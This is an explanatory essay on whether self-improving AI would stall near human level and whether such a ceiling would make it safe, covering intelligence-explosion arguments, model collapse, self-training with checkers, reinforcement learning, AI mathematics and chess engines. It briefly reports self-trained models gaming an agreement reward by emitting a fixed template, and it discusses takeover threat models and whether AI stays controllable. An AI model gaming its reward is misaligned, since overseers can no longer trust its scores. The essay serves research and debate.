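# Could self-improving AI hit a capability ceiling, and would a ceiling near human level make it safe?

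## What a ceiling on self-improving AI would mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Some researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Others expect it to stall. They usually argue that AI learns from what people have written, so it can at best catch up with what people know. This view can easily lead to the conclusion that there is little to fear, since an AI that stops near human level would be no more able to take over the world than a clever person is.

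Understanding AI's November 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* compares AI to a physics student who reaches the edge of what physicists know after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would teach her very little and would not make her a superhuman physicist. The author suspects that AI will plateau near human level on many tasks for the same reason, though he thinks it "entirely possible" that AI will eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. His confidence about safety also rests partly on his view that knowledge about rockets, chips and weapons is spread across separate organisations, so no single system is likely to command all of it.

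The popular version of the argument combines two claims. The first is that AI has a capability ceiling near human level, meaning a level of ability that further effort does not raise. The second is that an AI at that ceiling would be safe. Neither claim follows from the other. Someone could accept the ceiling and still worry about a million copies of a competent fraudster, or reject the ceiling and still think that AI would be harmless if it did stay at human level. In the forum discussion *why do people think intelligence will be easy*, a commenter raised only the second claim, asking whether a ceiling at ten times average adult human intelligence would not greatly reduce the threat. The answer depends on what a mind of limited ability can do with many copies, speed and access, so facts about how machines learn cannot settle it.

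### How the loop works

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a variety in which the score comes from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Training and running a model both take compute, which means either the amount of calculation or the hardware that supplies it. After training, the developer can run many copies of the model at once, and each running copy is called an instance.

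An AI model can do much of the work of building its successor. It writes code for the training run, generates training data, and runs experiments to find out which changes help. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of a model that invents mathematics problems and keeps only those whose answers check out. The company then uses the improved code, data and methods to train a successor, which does the same jobs better. This is a self-improvement loop even if people still choose the goals and approve the results. Companies have begun to measure how much it speeds up their research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see a path to fully automated AI research, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

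People use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it in *When AI builds itself* for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, found that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* traces an older, narrower sense to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 used the term for a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. The broadest of these senses suits the question of a ceiling best, because a real ceiling would stop the loop whether or not people were still taking part in it.

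### Good's argument and the step a ceiling would break

The classic case for expecting the loop to run far past human ability comes from a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. The reasoning of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
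2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 needs further argument, since a machine could be a better designer than any human and still fail to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies it in *The Singularity*. A machine that designs better than people do can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design. People designed this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself.

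This step fails at a ceiling, because the argument depends on a better designer always having a better machine to design. Even if the machine were the best AI engineer in existence, the best it could design would be a cheaper or faster version of itself with the same abilities, so step 4 would have nothing to repeat.

A ceiling near human level would limit how far the self-improvement loop could go, but it would not keep the loop from starting. The 1965 wording of the argument would fail at step 1, because nobody would ever build the ultraintelligent machine it requires, but an earlier version required less. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had the process begin once a machine was "good enough" to work on designing an even better one. Chalmers likewise allows that the loop could in principle start from a system well below human intelligence, provided that it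 could improve itself or design its successors.

Chalmers also names the stages, which helps to locate the ceiling. His equivalence premise holds that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. His extension premise holds that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow, and his amplification premise holds that this will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A ceiling at the level of the best human mind would contradict the extension premise, while a somewhat higher ceiling would contradict only the amplification premise. The extension and amplification premises both rest on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising place to attack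 the argument.

In his best-known line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided, as Gizmodo recounts, that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that condition. A limit on the machine's intelligence would not meet it, because the condition concerns how the machine behaves.

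### Three kinds of ceiling

People who say AI will hit a ceiling may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A ceiling can come from the training method. *human all too human*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that teaching AI everything people know might produce human-level AI, but superintelligence has to learn things people do not know. To do that, an AI needs to explore and get feedback from the world about which of its discoveries work. If this is right, a model that only imitates human text has a ceiling, and developers can get past it by training the model another way. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, disputes the premise that human data limits an AI to human level, arguing that a student can exceed the teacher using only the teacher's material.

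A task can also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, every position has a best move, or several equally good ones, and *What is Vinge’s principle?* points out that no intelligence can play better than that. An adult who has learned the game will draw with a superintelligence every time. Few tasks are this limited. The AI Alignment Forum entry on *rich domain* arranges examples along a spectrum from noughts and crosses, through chess and Go, to the real world. Above Go, it places noughts and crosses played in the real world, where a player could distract the opponent or tamper with the board. A child can learn to play the logical game perfectly, but nobody has shown what the best possible play is once such physical actions are allowed.

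A ceiling on intelligence in general would be a level that no system could exceed by any method, across tasks as a whole. Only this kind of ceiling would stop recursive self-improvement for good. It could exist because no more capable mind is possible, or because more capable minds are possible but nothing at or below human level can build one. Chalmers considers the possibility that human-like minds sit on a local peak, with no easy path to anything higher. Physics presumably limits what any computer can do, but that doesn't establish how much room there is just above human ability, which is what matters. *Don't Fear the Reaper* argues that an AI can improve its predictions only so far by modifying itself. A critic replied that this bound is no comfort if it lies far into the superhuman range.

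Many arguments for a ceiling generalize from a fact about a training method to a conclusion about intelligence in general. The textbook argument, for example, may show that reading more books stops helping, but the student could also have learned something new by doing experiments in a laboratory.

### Ceilings and slowdowns

Progress that merely slows down can look like a ceiling for a long time. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with successive generations of AI that are 10 per cent, 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent more intelligent than their predecessors. If the gains keep halving, there is a true ceiling, because they compound to a total of only about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

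Now suppose that the gains shrink a little less quickly, so that the first is 10 per cent, the second is half of the first, the third is a third of it, the fourth is a quarter of it, and so on. Ability then grows without limit, although it takes some 620 generations to double. The two sequences are identical for the first two steps and differ by less than a percentage point at the third, so an observer at that stage could not tell which was under way. It is also unclear what a 10 per cent gain in intelligence is. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, so he limits it to scales that roughly agree with ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent than whom.

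The strength of the self-improvement loop is separate from the height of the ceiling. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) compares the loop to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. Below one, the reaction dies away, which Yudkowsky calls a fizzle; slightly above one, it grows steadily, and far above one, it explodes. In his fizzle scenario, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million of them achieve only a little more than one does and are not worth the cost. The loop fizzles because the returns are too small, which could happen even if a greater mind than von Neumann's were possible. It is just as coherent for a very strong loop to reach a low ceiling within months and stop there.

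A shortage may slow AI progress without setting a permanent ceiling. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the trend stalls, either because returns to scale flatten out or because the world cannot make enough chips and electricity. The second problem would be a slowdown, since more power stations would fix it. A lack of training data may be similar. Transformer reports that the two sides in the dispute over data disagree far more about when AI will overcome the shortage than about whether it will. One side says months, and the other says perhaps five or twenty years. A delay of years could be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe, but it would not be enough for a plan that relies on a permanent ceiling.

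### Which humans, and at what?

"Human level" covers a wide range of ability. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) suggests that the worst human chess players may play about as badly as anyone possibly could, which would make the human range in chess run from the bottom of the scale to the world champion. If so, we would learn almost nothing about how well a machine plays chess from hearing that it plays at human level.

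Writers on self-improvement use different human benchmarks. For Chalmers, human-level AI matches the average person, while Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass everyone. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes a forecasting team's definitions, which measure AI against the best engineer at a leading AI company and, for a later milestone, the best AI researcher. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra instead considers a whole sector of work. She asks when machines could just barely keep it going without humans, when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the humans would, and when removing the humans would make it more productive.

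These choices change what AI could do under a ceiling "at human level". If the ceiling were the average person's ability, AI could not do most expert work, at least on its own. AI that could equal the best human in every field at once would already be something new, because no human mind has ever held all those abilities together, as a reply to *human all too human* observes. For the claim that AI will stall at human level, the most useful reading is in between, with AI about as able as a skilled human professional across most intellectual work. By Cotra's measure, enough such AIs might run an entire sector without any one of them surpassing the best humans in it.

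Even if we specify which humans we mean, a single level describes AI poorly because its abilities are so uneven. In mid-2026, Anthropic assessed that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Such a system can be above human level in some abilities and below it in others. Chalmers allows for this by restating his argument without any general notion of intelligence. He needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and then asks which other abilities rise along with it. Better programming might bring more scientific skill but not more wisdom.

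A ceiling could therefore hold for some abilities and not others. If good judgement about research had a low ceiling and the self-improvement loop depended on it, everything else might stall too. If the loop didn't depend on it, programming might keep improving while judgement stayed where it was. The same unevenness complicates the claim about danger. An AI that was worse than most managers at running a company but better than any human at breaking into computer networks might be at human level on average, and that average would be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

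## How a model can surpass the data it learns from

### The imitation argument

The strongest case for a ceiling near human level starts from how training scores a language model. In next-word prediction, a model gets the best possible score when its probabilities exactly match human writing. Such a model would repeat our mistakes as often as we make them. If people get a certain physics question wrong nine times in ten, a perfect imitator will too, and a model that always answered correctly would score worse.

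Extra compute can bring a model closer to that target, but it can't change the target. Letting the model write its own training data doesn't obviously help either, since everything it writes derives from what it learned from people. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, seems to show that it can't help. As stated in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), the theorem says that a learner's output cannot contain more information about an unknown mechanism than its observations and background knowledge already did. By this reasoning, a model that only recombines human text could never learn anything about the world that wasn't already in the text.

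Later stages of training may not get a model past the limits of its data. In these stages, developers often have people grade the model's answers. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that the grades may stop being informative once the model is as good as the graders.

The theorem and the point about perfect imitation are both true, but the argument also depends on the false assumption that human text contains only what humans know.

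### Records of things nobody understood

In an example on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares imagine an AI trained only on texts written up to 1601. The texts don't mention the astronomer Tycho Brahe, but the AI has to predict every planetary position he wrote in his journal. Brahe never found the laws that govern the planets, but his observations later allowed Johannes Kepler to discover that planets move in ellipses, which inspired Newton's theory of gravitation.

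Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. The AI scores better if it predicts when this will happen, so training strengthens any part of it that helps to work out how planets move. This works even though Brahe could not have done it himself, because the position of Mars determined the numbers he wrote down.

Human writing is full of similar records. People often write down outcomes they could not have predicted, such as the weather, the results of experiments and whether a patient recovered. A model that predicted such records as well as possible would have to learn things that the people who wrote them did not know.

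All of this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the journal already contained the information about orbits. Zenil and colleagues distinguish between the information that data contain and the information that a learner with limited resources can extract from them. Suppose that one box in a row of 1,024 contains a coin. The row fully determines the coin's position, which is 10 bits of information. A learner that has opened half the boxes has, on average, 5.5 of those bits, and it can get the rest by opening more boxes, with nothing added to the row. Factoring a large number is similar, since the number determines its factors but finding them may still take enormous work. The theorem does set a ceiling on what anyone could learn from human text, but it gives no reason to think that humans are near it.

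Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the example only that predicting humans is enough to surpass them "in principle". They treat it as a separate question whether present-day architectures, training methods and data are good enough. As evidence that these may not be, they mention that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. That should not be very surprising. Zenil and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce the same observations, so a model can predict well without having found the true one. Astronomers before Kepler, for example, predicted eclipses with a theory that had the Sun going round the Earth.

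A model can also surpass its sources by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that each of a thousand people answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and that their wrong answers are all different. A perfect imitator that gives each answer as often as they do will be right 60 per cent of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer instead, it will be right every time. The imitation argument fails here because a model's probabilities can match people's without its answers doing so. This method doesn't work where most people make the same mistake, so it can produce a very reliable expert but probably not a new theory of gravity.

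### Training a model on its own outputs

Human text is in limited supply, whereas a model can write as much as anyone will pay for. Self-training means training a model on outputs that it or an earlier version produced. If nobody filters those outputs, there is a simple reason why the model should not improve. Call the current model's probabilities Q and its successor's probabilities R. When the successor trains on text from the current model, its expected score, where lower is better, is

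expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the entropy of the current model, a measure of how unpredictable its outputs are, and it does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor departs from the current model. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so Zenil and colleagues conclude that the best possible successor is an exact copy.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 80 per cent. A successor trained on these answers has an expected loss of 0.72 bits per answer if it copies the proportions. If it learns to be right 30 per cent of the time, its loss rises to 0.76 bits, and training will push it back towards 20 per cent. Unlike Brahe's journal, which contained information about the sky, a model's unfiltered outputs contain information only about the model, so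 a successor can't improve by copying them.

### Model collapse

In practice the successor won't be an exact copy, because it learns from a finite sample. The resulting errors tend to go in one direction. A "model" that is just a bell curve, with a centre and a spread, shows why. We draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood (the standard method, which picks the curve that makes the sample most probable), replace the old curve with the new one, and repeat.

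The new curve's centre is the average of the sample. The 100 numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the spread around that average comes out slightly too small. With N numbers in each sample, the expected variance, which is the square of the spread, changes from one generation to the next as follows:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/N) × old variance.

With N = 100, the curve loses 1 per cent of its variance per generation on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of the original. A typical run ends at only about 13 per cent, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

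Rare outcomes disappear first. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 draws has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, a model that only repeats what it has seen can never produce it again. Zenil and colleagues measure variety as the chance that two draws differ, and derive the same loss of 1/N per generation for a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. If the sample size stays fixed, such a model ends up repeating a single outcome forever.

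Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this loss of variety and accuracy over generations of training on model outputs. A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises that paper as showing that indiscriminate training on model-generated data makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes the resulting worry that, as AI-generated text spreads, developers will unintentionally train later models on it and the models' errors will compound.

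The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In the bell-curve example, increasing the sample size from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the expected loss over 100 generations from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. More importantly, the example discards all the earlier data at every step, which a sensible developer would not do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares this with adding each generation's outputs to the existing data. In the linear models they analyse, replacing the data makes the squared error grow in proportion to the number of generations, whereas accumulating it keeps the error below a fixed limit.

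By generation n, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pile, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/n². These contributions, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. The expected squared error is therefore at most about 64 per cent higher than that of a model trained on the real data alone, however long the process continues. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to a larger family of statistical models.

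The share of real data can even shrink towards zero. In a simplified calculation by Zenil and colleagues, real data make up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter, and so on. After 99 updates, only 1 per cent of the model's original error remains. If the share shrinks faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains permanently.

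*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result for synthetic data that are systematically wrong. In its linear model, even a small proportion of bad synthetic data eventually stops further data from helping. The remaining error is at least proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so eliminating it requires discarding nearly all of the bad data. This is compatible with the more reassuring results, because keeping the real data prevents errors from growing without limit but does not stop the model from learning the errors in the synthetic data.

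So model collapse is a real danger, but a careful developer can manage it fairly well. Even preventing it completely only preserves what was in the human data. For the model to improve, something has to separate its better outputs from its worse ones.

### Adding a checker

A checker is anything that can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several that work by exact rules, including answer keys, software tests and proof checkers, and others that are trained models. The textbook also describes STaR, an early method from 2022 for using a checker with a language model. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that succeeded.

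Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each problem in a large collection, and the developer has it attempt every problem 16 times. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is 0.8 to the power of 16, or about 3 per cent, so the developer gets at least one correct answer on about 97 per cent of the problems. If a perfect checker picks out the correct answers, the successor can train on solutions that are far better than the model's usual work, without any human having to know the answers.

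Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose this one accepts every correct answer but also 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it keeps all 20 correct answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so about 71 per cent of the kept answers are correct, compared with 20 per cent of the original attempts. If the successor learns to match that 71 per cent, another round might raise accuracy further.

Whether another round of filtering helps depends on why the checker makes mistakes. If it accepts wrong answers at random, a second round raises the proportion of correct answers from 71 to 96 per cent. But if it always accepts one kind of wrong answer and rejects all others, the first round leaves only that kind. The successor's wrong answers are then all of that kind too, so the proportion stays at 71 per cent in every later round. A loop can therefore level off because of a flaw in the checker, even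 when the model could learn much more.

If a model never produces a correct answer, the checker has nothing to keep. This is the method's most serious limitation, although "never" is hard to establish. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 2 per cent chance of solving a given problem within 16 attempts, but a 63 per cent chance within 1,000. Using more compute to make more attempts can therefore yield correct answers to a problem the model had seemed unable to solve.

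The checker's verdicts are also most informative on problems the model solves half the time, where each verdict provides one bit of information. At a success rate of 20 per cent, a verdict provides 0.72 bits on average, and at 0 or 100 per cent it provides none, because the result was already certain. As the model improves, it will run out of useful problems unless someone or something keeps producing harder ones.

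Zenil and colleagues doubt that a model can improve itself through imitation alone, but they accept that it can improve if a checker tests its output. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who won, and a theorem-proving system can generate its own proofs because a proof checker rejects the bad ones. They think open-ended science is harder because a scientist often has to invent the test as well as the theory. They also warn that if the same family of models supplies both the answers and the verdicts, scores may rise only because the models increasingly agree with each other.

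### Where self-training levels off

Researchers have built many small versions of this loop, and most of them stop improving after a few rounds.

In one early success, a small model improved using almost no outside information. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave it one prompt naming a topic and no example problems. The model played two roles, a proposer that invented problems and a solver that attempted them. For arithmetic and algebra there was no checker, so the training procedure treated the solver's most common answer as correct. It rewarded the proposer for problems on which some but not all of the solver's answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 79 to 95 per cent on three-digit multiplication and from 44 to 60 per cent on linear equations. In programming, where the proposer wrote tests and the computer ran them, it rose from 32 to 39 per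 cent.

Some of this improvement came from learning to format answers rather than from learning to reason. When Chen and colleagues trained the model with a reward for formatting alone, it reached 83 per cent on multiplication and 55 per cent on linear equations. Formatting could therefore account for about 11 of the 16 points gained on linear equations.

Treating the most common answer as correct works as long as the model is right more often than it makes any single mistake. When the most common answer is wrong, the same procedure makes the model more confident in the mistake. A model can score highly for agreement even more easily by giving the same answer to every question. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models, after prolonged training on their own agreement, ignored the question and produced a fixed template.

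Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed a proposer-and-solver system called R-Zero through 15 rounds of mathematics training. Accuracy on problems held back for testing peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. To find out why, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers from each round and measured how much worse it predicted those from the next. By round 3 the difference was zero, meaning that the next round's questions and answers contained almost nothing new. From then on, the system was mostly training on things it could already do. This is close to self-imitation, where the best possible result is an exact copy.

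Other self-training loops show a similar pattern. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports that when a small model was trained on medical exam questions, STaR and a related method improved at first and then declined within five rounds. A likely reason is that a model solves easy problems far more often than hard ones, so it trains mostly on solutions to easy problems. A new method that gathered more solutions to hard problems kept improving throughout, although by less each round. In *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a model trained to write spreadsheet formulas improved from 63.4 to 69.1 per cent accuracy on one test over four rounds, then stayed around 69.

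In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compare today's AI to the simple machines in a theory by John von Neumann. He thought that a machine below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than itself. Above that level, each machine could build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang hypothesize that language models remain below an equivalent threshold because they can't adequately simulate and inspect their own workings. The analogy is interesting, but nobody has a measure of complexity that would show which side of the threshold a given model is on.

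A much more ordinary explanation for the leveling off is that these experiments mostly keep the same small model, source of problems and scoring method throughout. In experiments on a coding task, Liu, Qi and colleagues (*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, 2026) found that lasting improvement requires each round to contain more that the model can learn than the last. They suggest enlarging the model as it improves, bringing in new tasks and context from outside, and letting gains in one of the model's roles strengthen the others. AI companies make changes like these between model generations. The experiments are therefore good evidence that self-improvement will level off when the model, problems and scoring stay fixed, but rather weak evidence about what happens when AI also helps to improve them.

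A model can sometimes help build the missing checker. Nobody can observe how large a patient's tumour would have been if she had taken a different drug, so there are no correct answers for a model to train on. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small simulated worlds as computer programs. Running each program answers any such question about its simulated world. A model improved its causal reasoning by training on simulators it had written itself. The researchers tested only one round of this, so it is unclear how much more a model would gain from further rounds.

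### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Reinforcement learning with a checker has greatly improved language models' scores in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. If it adds no new abilities, the original training on human text might still limit what the models can do.

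To test this, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, meaning the same model before reinforcement learning. They count how many problems each solves in one attempt, and how many it solves at least once in many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, found that training raised the success rate for single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems. But the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell as training went on, and the base model eventually overtook the trained one. Training had apparently made the model rely more on approaches that usually worked, and less on unusual approaches that occasionally solved a hard problem.

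A later paper, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), identified 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, the paper found that much longer training modestly improved reasoning, raising accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent.

The changes to the model's behaviour can be surprisingly small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose success rate on 120 hard competition problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's choice of next word wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of the text and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Just making the base model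 begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of it. These results make it unlikely that the training taught this model much new mathematics.

The best argument on the other side is that improving a model's accuracy on each step can greatly raise its chance of completing a long chain of reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70 per cent, that probability rises to about 17 per cent. To test this, they invented unfamiliar systems of algebra, trained models only on single operations, and then gave them problems that combined two to five. Success on the longer problems closely followed the combined probability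 of getting each step right. Training also made the models worse at some problems they could solve before.

A sceptic could reply that a success rate of 0.24 per cent is not zero, since the base model would solve the problem about once in 410 attempts. I think that is a reasonable reply for a problem with five steps, but it fails for one with twenty.

 

Over twenty steps, the base model would need about 29 billion attempts for each success, and the trained model about 1,250. No developer would see the base model succeed, so whether to call the result a new ability or an old one made reliable is mostly a question of wording. The higher success rate also matters for the loop, because a checker can reward a model only on problems that the model sometimes solves. Once practice on short problems enables the model to solve some longer ones, it can start to learn from those as well.

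Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had, that does not imply a ceiling near human level. The experiments compare a trained model with its own base model, not with people. A base model's rarest successes could be well beyond what most people can do, and a model that achieved them every time would be superhuman.

### Results in mathematics

Learning with a checker should work especially well in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the program Lean tests whether each step follows logically from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results encoded in it. People still need to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

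On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or about 9 per cent. Of those 372, it solved 63 per cent completely and special cases of another 27 per cent, and 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. A 9 per cent success rate is valuable when there is a reliable way to recognise the successes.

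The most important of these results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones. The article quotes the mathematician Alexander Dunn calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer similarly describes finding one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two other problems in the release, although the problems "could not be farther apart".

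These cases suggest that the imitation argument is only partly right. The ideas did come from human mathematicians, and the data-processing inequality still holds. But the literature also had consequences that nobody had worked out, just as Brahe's journal contained the orbit of Mars. A model that knows all the published tricks, and can try them where no specialist would think to, can make a lot of progress without inventing a new one.

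*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. It is hard to tell how much of this ability came from training with checkers and how much from the models' size or long searches while answering. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of its October results.

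On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859 without success, so Claude had no human proof to imitate. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", came to more than 250,000 pages.

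## What chess shows about passing human level

There is no agreed way to measure how far the mathematics of late 2026 goes beyond the work of a good human mathematician, but chess has ratings that measure how far machines surpass people. People and machines have played millions of rated games, each with a definite result, and the record covers the whole period in which machines approached and passed the best humans.

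### Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, from the gap d between the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each expect to score 0.5 per game, and a player rated 100 points higher than the opponent expects 0.64. At a gap of 700 rating points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so the stronger player expects 1/1.018, or about 0.98 per game, which is a score of about 98 from 100 games. Each further 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten.

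The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change none of its predictions. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who play one another, and humans and chess engines (programs that play chess) mostly play in separate pools. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. A May 2026 list from CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test engines, puts the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792. The gap is 910 points, but the exact figure means little. Ratings differ even between engine lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant of chess and 3,829 in another.

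### Passing the world champion

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions by features that human experts had chosen. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Deep Blue played far better than any of the people who programmed it. It looked ahead at how the game might go, as they tried to do themselves, but did so much faster and more accurately.

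Chess engines kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best human players. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, presented a graph of computer chess ratings from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year.

In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a chess program that didn't rely on human knowledge of the game. Until then, someone could still have argued that engines owed their strength to that knowledge plus raw speed.

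### How AlphaZero taught itself

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. A neural network receives a position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win).
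2. A search then explores what might follow. It tries out many continuations, preferring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. It ends with a new set of probabilities, based on how often it visited each move.
3. The program uses these improved probabilities to choose moves for both sides until the game is over, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its prediction moves closer to the actual result and its first guesses about moves come closer to what the search found.
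5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment in step 4 makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of that result, π represents the probabilities from the search, and p represents the network's own probabilities. The last term discourages needlessly large numbers inside the network.

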